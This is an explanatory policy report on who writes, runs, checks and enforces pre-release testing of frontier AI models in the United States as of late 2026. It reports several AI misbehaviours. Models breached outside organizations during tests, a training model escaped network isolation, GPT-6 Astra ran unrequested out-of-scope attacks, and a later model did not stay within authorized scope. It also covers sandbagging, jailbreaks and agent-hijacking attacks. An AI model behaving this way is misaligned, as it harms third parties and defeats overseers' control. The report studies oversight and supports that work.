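# Who Sets and Enforces Testing Standards for AI Models Before Release: Federal Agencies, Developers, Private Verifiers and States

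## The five jobs in testing an AI model before release

Pre-deployment testing measures what an AI model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before its developer releases it or puts it to wide use. Developers do most of this testing. Government bodies in the United States and Britain also test some models by agreement with the companies, as do a few private organizations. In the United States, a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. AI developers have no equivalent agency, and who should write and enforce the rules for their tests is an open question.

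Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold moves as the field advances, and someone has to run the benchmarks to know whether a model qualifies. Brundage and colleagues point out that capability bears more directly on risk than computing power does, but most American bills and laws use a threshold that developers can calculate themselves, more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. The text of the pending federal FRONTIER Act published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) also counts operations used for later fine-tuning.

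Testers measure both what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. Suppose the worry is that a model could help a criminal break into a company's network. In a capability test, the tester builds a practice network with known weaknesses, gives the model the tools an intruder would have, and records how far it gets without human help. In a safeguard test, the tester takes a model that its developer has trained to refuse such requests and tries to get the help anyway, for instance by posing as a security researcher or by breaking the request into harmless-looking pieces. A high score on the capability test is a warning, but it is reassuring if the tester fails to get help in the safeguard test.

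A low capability score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the tester did too little elicitation, the work of drawing a skill out. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also warns of "sandbagging", in which someone prompts or trains a model to hide what it can do. A company that wanted a low score could therefore get one, which is a large part of why it matters who does the testing.

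### What the jobs are

Someone has to write the testing standard, run the tests, check them, decide whether to release the model, and enforce the rules against a developer that breaks them.

A testing standard is a written rule on what a developer must test, how to test it, and what result is acceptable. Its writers start with a theory of how harm could occur, turn it into a testable question, assemble the tasks and the elicitation method, and decide how to score the results. Much of this is technical, but setting the passing mark is less so, because no experiment can determine how much help to a would-be attacker is too much.

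Running the tests takes computing power, engineers and access to the model. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internal workings, and gray-box access lies in between. Some risks, such as deception by the model, are hard to assess from inputs and outputs alone.

Checking means that somebody other than the tester reviews the work, and American proposals differ on what the reviewer should look for. In a compliance audit, the auditor examines only whether a developer followed its own frontier AI framework, the published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk (commonly, harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose a framework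 commits its developer to a week of hacking tests, and to withholding a model only if it can shut down a national power grid. If the developer runs the tests and releases a model that can cripple a hospital, it passes its compliance audit, but an adequacy assessor could still object that the threshold for withholding a model was far too high. Illinois has passed legislation requiring yearly compliance audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would add adequacy assessments by licensed private verifiers, who according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026) would judge whether a company's framework and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels" of risk reduction.

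Deciding whether to release a model is a separate job from producing the evidence for that decision. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, state as a principle that a verifier's findings are evidence, and that regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them. At present, the developer usually decides whether to release a model.

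Enforcement covers fines, orders to restrict or withdraw a model, and lawsuits. Without it, a developer that breaks a standard risks mainly its reputation.

### Why different bodies can hold them

Other industries have split this work in different ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, and divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three. With radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Governments tended to keep more of the work where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the companies' claims expensive to verify.

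Stein and colleagues studied only nine cases and did not measure whether any of these regimes worked. They assume that a regime works when the auditor's traits fit the industry's conditions. The pattern is therefore better evidence of what governments have done than of what they ought to do. Based on it, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that require looking inside the model or that touch on national security, and that private firms, under public oversight, audit companies' governance and security and run simpler black-box tests.

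Thurnherr and colleagues consider the narrower question of who should develop the tests, and they describe four arrangements. A government institute can develop them alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of AI developers, but is expensive and does little to build expertise elsewhere. The institute can also hire contractors, which requires some coordination. Public bodies or AI companies can fund outside groups, which allows experimentation but weakens quality control. Finally, the companies can write the tests themselves, cheaply and with great expertise, but they have a clear conflict of interest.

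The choice depends on the test. Thurnherr and colleagues favor a government institute for tests that try to get detailed bioweapon instructions from a model, using deep access and perhaps classified data. They would fund several outside groups to measure how much a model helps a novice with biology that is already public, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same approach for black-box tests of hacking ability, because much of the necessary information is unclassified and expertise exists both inside and outside government. Executive Order 14409 has since instead placed a classified benchmark for hacking ability at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. But the advice dates from January 2025, and companies have since disclosed their own models' involvement in real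 cyberattacks, so the case for secrecy may well be stronger now.

Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between developing, running and interpreting a test are not always clear. Someone who did not build a test may misread its results. When a tester has to tune an elicitation method to a particular model, writing the method requires nearly the same access to that model as running it.

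Taking part in a test does not give an organization control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a joint test of AI agents in 2025 by the international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that groups with authority over a test's design, but none over the computing power, funding and model access behind it, never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues graded the projects themselves. But the distinction between designing a test and controlling the resources behind it also applies to an American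 agency that tests a model on a developer's computers, for as long as the developer allows.

### What each kind of body brings and lacks

The table gives the general position, drawing mainly on Stein and colleagues and on Thurnherr and colleagues. Particular bodies depart from it.

| | Access to the model | Technical skill | Security clearance | Independence from the developer | Legal power | Speed |
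|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | High, especially on its own model | Limited | None | Over its own release | Fast |
| A federal agency | By agreement, unless a law compels it | Has to be built up | Yes | High | Whatever Congress or the president grants | Often slow |
| An auditor the developer picks | Whatever the contract allows | Specialized | Varies | Weak | None | Fast |
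| A verifier the government licenses or appoints | Depends on the law behind it | Specialized | Varies | Higher, if the developer neither picks nor pays it | Little of its own | Slower, where the government has to tender |

Any testing arrangement needs the developer's advantages, but the people who judge the risk work for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers largely control who tests, who pays and what the public learns.

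Government testers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The main civilian one, in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until late 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Brundage and colleagues credit CAISI and its British counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is probably the best evidence that outside testing does some good. Those developers had agreed to the tests, so these cases are a poor guide to what would happen with an unwilling one. The center is also short of money. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The same report described officials there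 answering informally to a White House office, and independence from the companies is worth less if the center depends on a president who has his own views about the industry.

Only some tests require security clearance. Much of the work on biological risk does not, such as testing how well a model helps with laboratory troubleshooting. Some private staff can get clearance, but they still cannot see the most sensitive national-security material.

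Private auditors can be expert and quick, but they are less independent when the developer chooses and pays them. Kalkar and colleagues compare them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. An AI developer can likewise switch evaluators, and the evaluators know it. According to the Associated Press, the large companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or not use them at all. A government license alone does not solve this, since a licensed firm may still depend on the developer for its fee. Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the verifier.

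Legal power belongs to legislatures, and to the regulators and courts that apply their laws. States also have this power, and some have used it, but the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues list leave private bodies to assess AI systems. The need for speed can conflict with every other consideration. When harm is imminent and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the work to whoever can finish soonest, which may be the developer.

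### The law in December 2026

No federal statute requires developers to test a model before releasing it, and none assigns any of the five jobs. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes federal measures as largely voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, but whether these would survive a future federal law is disputed. Federal practice may already go further than the law requires. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a new Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities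 are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain while control of the government is divided between the parties.

### The example developer

A hypothetical case makes the arrangements easier to compare. A company has had $8 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual legal threshold, and set a release date. Forty-five days before that date, it finishes its own tests, which show that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.

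The company is large enough for the strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act, which begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The company's finding comes from a capability test, which doesn't show whether its safeguards would keep customers from using the capability. An outsider would not have long to find that out in 45 days. In the following sections, the discussion of each arrangement ends with what would happen to this release.

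## Testing by the developers themselves, from company frameworks to the White House Accord

Because no federal statute assigns the five jobs, a developer can do all of them itself. OpenAI did so with its model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, and published enough for outsiders to follow the main steps.

### How OpenAI tested and released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's testing standard is its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) introduced as "a living document". According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, staff would score every model on a four-level scale, once after training and again after trying to reduce its risks. OpenAI would not release a model whose second score was still high or critical. The company cut the scale to two levels in 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and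 a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must also do this during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's top leadership decides.

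Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened" (well-defended) critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Someone has to judge how many systems are "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

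On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious trigger, because the company acts before it has proof. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test the model.

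On August 18, OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. OpenAI took these steps partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

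On September 1, OpenAI described further evidence about Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

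An outside tester who knew nothing about the training data would have found it harder to judge how far to trust that perfect score. This is an advantage of self-testing, and OpenAI used it well here.

The safeguards were harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one in twelve attempts therefore got past Astra's own training. OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches accounts for misuse, and it judged that these layers together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, so OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also decided what the word meant.

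OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this could affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The rollout began with selected customers on September 3 (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), 27 days after the first public warning.

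OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but it shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. The same document says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The people who make, review and oversee these decisions all belong to OpenAI or the foundation.

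### What a company can bind itself to

Two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the timing to models approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly written in 2023. There are good reasons to revise a rule when the models it was written for first appear. OpenAI wanted to cover training as well as release, and some of the changes look stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration, and by November it reported that it had introduced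 safety cases into its process.

Companies can loosen their own rules as well as tighten them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did so in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic replaced the policy's old structure with one built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

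There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals gain ground and the world may be no safer. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic's revision suggests that a company cannot reliably hold itself to a rule its competitors don't share. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, which fits that reading.

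Publishing a framework still constrains a company somewhat, because employees can cite it when arguing about a launch date and outsiders can compare it with what the company does. New legislation also increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to California's law and the European Union's code of practice. A legal duty to follow its own framework means a company faces more serious consequences for a breach, but the company still writes the framework and can pass a compliance audit against a weak one.

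### What outside testers found

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited outside groups to test its models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outsiders apply their own methods in areas such as deception and offensive hacking. The company treats the results as a supplement to its own tests.

OpenAI ran a "honeypot" test that used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best keeps to what its developers intend. An outside test later changed this assessment.

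The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were all simulated, and The Next Web described them in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

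OpenAI found that Astra strayed less than the older model, while the institute found that it completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often. Both results can be right, because the institute counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination. A more capable model could try less often and still succeed more often. The tasks also differed, and perhaps the versions of the model did too. But someone who had read only OpenAI's account would have formed too favorable a view of Astra's behavior. The institute reported its result on September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

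METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also examined the companies that develop them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they monitored AI use inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public report, in which it could disclose only the non-public facts that the developers approved. Readers learned much more than they would have from a product launch, but they could not tell what the companies had withheld.

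METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had only two days at OpenAI's offices at first, and six in total after further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they acknowledged was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

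### Evaluators inside the company

Experience of this kind strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. A tester who can only query the model before launch learns little about that. GovAI recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, their security permissions, and the alignment of the models. It also calls for continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising alarms.

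In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each pledged to admit embedded evaluators. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, welcomed the pledges, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

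OpenAI signed four pilot agreements in November and described them in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff they speak to |
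| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than the broad survey it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and also publishes findings |

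These agreements give outsiders more than they usually get. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce likewise set out the conditions for its staff's work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

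Critics compare the pilots with what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they get no access to OpenAI's internal chat, that their engagements are short, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The lack of a compliance audit is probably the most important of these gaps for enforcing a company's standard.

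Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, also objected. They have a dispute with the company, but they also know its practices firsthand. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why OpenAI was haggling with auditors over access that Altman had already promised publicly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the same complaint among other AI safety researchers.

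OpenAI says that embedded assessors need a defined scope and security rules, and that norms for this work don't yet exist. Both points are fair. Competitors and foreign governments would like to see the same source code, and no auditor can look at everything. But OpenAI sets the limits, separately for each assessor. Access depends on agreements that the company was free not to sign and is free not to renew.

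### When the test itself does harm

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a developer can cause damage by testing a model before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI got past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November disclosures.

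A testing standard therefore has to cover the conditions of the test as well as the passing mark. OpenAI has acknowledged that before the July incident it did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it estimated would take roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored runs themselves. It also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them for itself, and a rival could skip them to save computing power. The same gap affects outside testers, who also need safe conditions. In response, OpenAI sent its testing partners recommended security controls in August.

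### The White House Accord

The federal government responded to the summer's events with another set of voluntary promises. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and assign oversight to a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

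This arrangement resembles the way public companies handle their accounts, with internal controls, an audit committee and an outside auditor. In accounting, however, the law backs each of these. Public companies must have audits, auditors answer to a regulator, and executives can go to prison for certifying false accounts, whereas the accord has no penalties.

Little is known about how anyone will monitor the accord. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton is presumably the overseer Trump had in mind. He could embarrass a company that broke its promises, and the White House has other ways to pressure one, but the accord itself gives him no power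 to fine companies or stop a release.

For now, the companies are interpreting their own commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the embedded assessments to the accord, under which it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The pilots plausibly meet that description. But thezvi notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-level access. The accord's vague commitment may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from a specific one.

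### How far to trust self-testing

Developers know their own models and can act quickly on what they find. OpenAI issued a public warning only days after its worrying results on Astra, and an agency or licensed verifier would struggle to match that speed. Developers also pay for most of the testing, including tests that nobody else has thought of yet. They will sometimes act against their commercial interest because of their own results. With Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training, limited one product and shelved another, though no federal statute required it to.

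But OpenAI chose to publish these cases. Outsiders cannot tell how often a company found something worrying and released the model anyway, or stopped testing before it found anything. The Hugging Face incident had also put OpenAI under intense scrutiny during those months, so its caution may not be typical. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested those claims.

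A more basic weakness is that one company does several jobs. OpenAI's engineers may have run excellent tests on Astra, but OpenAI also wrote the threshold, decided that the safeguards were sufficient and chose what to disclose, all while rewriting the framework. An error or bias at any of these steps could pass through the others. The British test, run by a body that did not depend on OpenAI for funding, is the clearest example of what an independent check can add. Self-testing seems indispensable as a source of evidence, but the case for also leaving the final decision to the developer is much weaker. It rests mainly on speed and on the lack, so far, of anyone better equipped.

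### What would happen to the example developer's release

Suppose the example developer has a framework like OpenAI's. It would first have to classify its finding that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack. If the practice network was poorly defended, the company could reasonably call the capability High, since the Critical level requires success against hardened targets. Harder tests could settle whether the capability is Critical, but the company would be under no outside pressure to run them.

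If the example developer does run them and rates the model Critical, it would have to secure its development work immediately and then test its safeguards. OpenAI took 27 days to get from its first warning to a restricted release, so the developer, with 45 days left, could copy that approach and still meet its launch date. An embedded assessment is harder to fit in. A six-week engagement like Transluce's would leave three days to read the findings and fix anything, and a four-month one like Apollo Research's would run well past the launch.

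The company's leaders could also decide that waiting would achieve nothing because a rival is about to release a similar model. They could revise the framework to say so, publish the revision and launch on schedule. The example developer has not signed the White House Accord, but even if it had, nobody could use the accord to stop the launch.

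## The Commerce Department's testing center and the plans to have NIST write the standards

The American counterpart of the British institute that tested Astra is a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes mostly voluntary technical standards on subjects from measurement to encryption. The center tests AI models when their developers agree. Several members of Congress want NIST to write safety standards that developers must meet, so how well the center has handled its current, smaller job matters.

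### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of interested groups, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute's standards were voluntary.

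Investing News Network saw a sharp break with the Biden years, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as more or less the same. The list of tasks mostly supports FedScoop's view. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers, its work on voluntary standards and its unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. It put more emphasis on foreign models, which it was to check for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert malicious behavior.

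The second renaming followed an order President Trump signed in late September 2026 telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By early November the center had become CAISSI. For now the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so the name alone doesn't change the center's work. But Congress has never established the center in law, and the two renamings show how easily an administration can reshape it.

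### What developers agree to

The voluntary agreements began in August 2024, when the institute signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The companies and the institute also agreed to research together how to measure and reduce risks. The institute, working with the British institute, would tell the companies about possible safety improvements.

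In terms of the five jobs, the center designs and runs its own tests and gives the results to the developer, which decides whether to release the model. There is nothing to enforce, because the center has no legal power to demand a model, order a fix or delay a launch, and a company that never signs an agreement faces no penalty.

The private reports can still be valuable. In September 2025, OpenAI said the center's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The staff combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which inserts an attacker's instructions into material the agent reads, and could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

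That account comes from OpenAI. Cooperation was easy in this case because the company wanted the flaws fixed and could fix them quickly. A finding that forced a developer to delay a launch would be a harder test of the agreements, and there is no public example of one.

### Two published evaluations

In December 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's model o1, which covered hacking, biology and software development. For the hacking part, the American testers gave o1 a set of 40 publicly available challenges. It solved 18 of them (45%), while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the comparison models solved.

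The institutes warned that their findings were preliminary and that they had limited time and resources. They did not say whether o1 was safe to release, and they could not have determined this from the scores because nobody had decided beforehand what score would be too high. The challenges were also public, so some of the solutions could have been in the model's training data. To address the same concern with Astra, OpenAI built a new test from recent flaws.

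The center published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the center built with other agencies and universities. In simulated hijacking attacks, agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

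Gaps that large are unlikely to result from how the testers set up the comparison. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the center needed no agreement with the company and owed it no confidentiality. The result also suited the administration, and Lutnick presented it as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the center can do competent technical work, but weaker evidence that it would publish equally unfavorable results about an American company.

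NIST has also published guidance on such testing. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a general guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. A draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, is more relevant to frontier developers. The most specific document, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of the test, run it and report the results. All three are voluntary, and none sets a score above which a developer should withhold a model.

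### The center in late 2026

By November 2026 the center was poorly equipped to take on more work. Its budget was $10 million, and the example developer spends about 400 times that on AI each year. In April the center's new director lost the job within days of being hired, according to the Associated Press, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

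The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had urged policymakers to give it more money and support. The center published no such reports during the summer when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. It may have kept testing models and reporting privately to developers, but outsiders have no way to know. The British institute published its finding about Astra in September, so it is possible to make the results of such testing public.

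Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center reported informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about their account.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter. He argues that this favors executive discretion and secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others hope that being close to the president might bring more prominence, and perhaps more money, to a center with a tiny budget and no permanent head.

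These readings are compatible, since an office can gain funds and lose independence at the same time. The arrangement is worrying because it is informal. If a formal rule gave the White House 30 days to comment on a report, everyone would know who could ask for changes and when. With an informal channel, readers of the center's next report could not tell what an official had asked it to leave out. The best early sign of the center's independence would be whether it starts publishing again and includes results that embarrass an American developer.

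The center's purpose has also become less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what part government testing plays if the largest companies are also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders. The government can test against secrets that it can't share with private firms, but the administration has given the classified hacking benchmark to the NSA, which leaves the center with unclassified work that private evaluators can also do. Its remaining advantage over them is that no developer pays it, which helps only if it is free to report what it finds.

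The center could get a larger budget. A House discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have established it in law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would be ten times its present budget.

### Cantwell's turn toward binding standards

In February 2026, the leading proposal for the center still relied entirely on voluntary measures. Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican Senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn had reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill would also create testbeds with the national laboratories. A software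 trade association praised it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.

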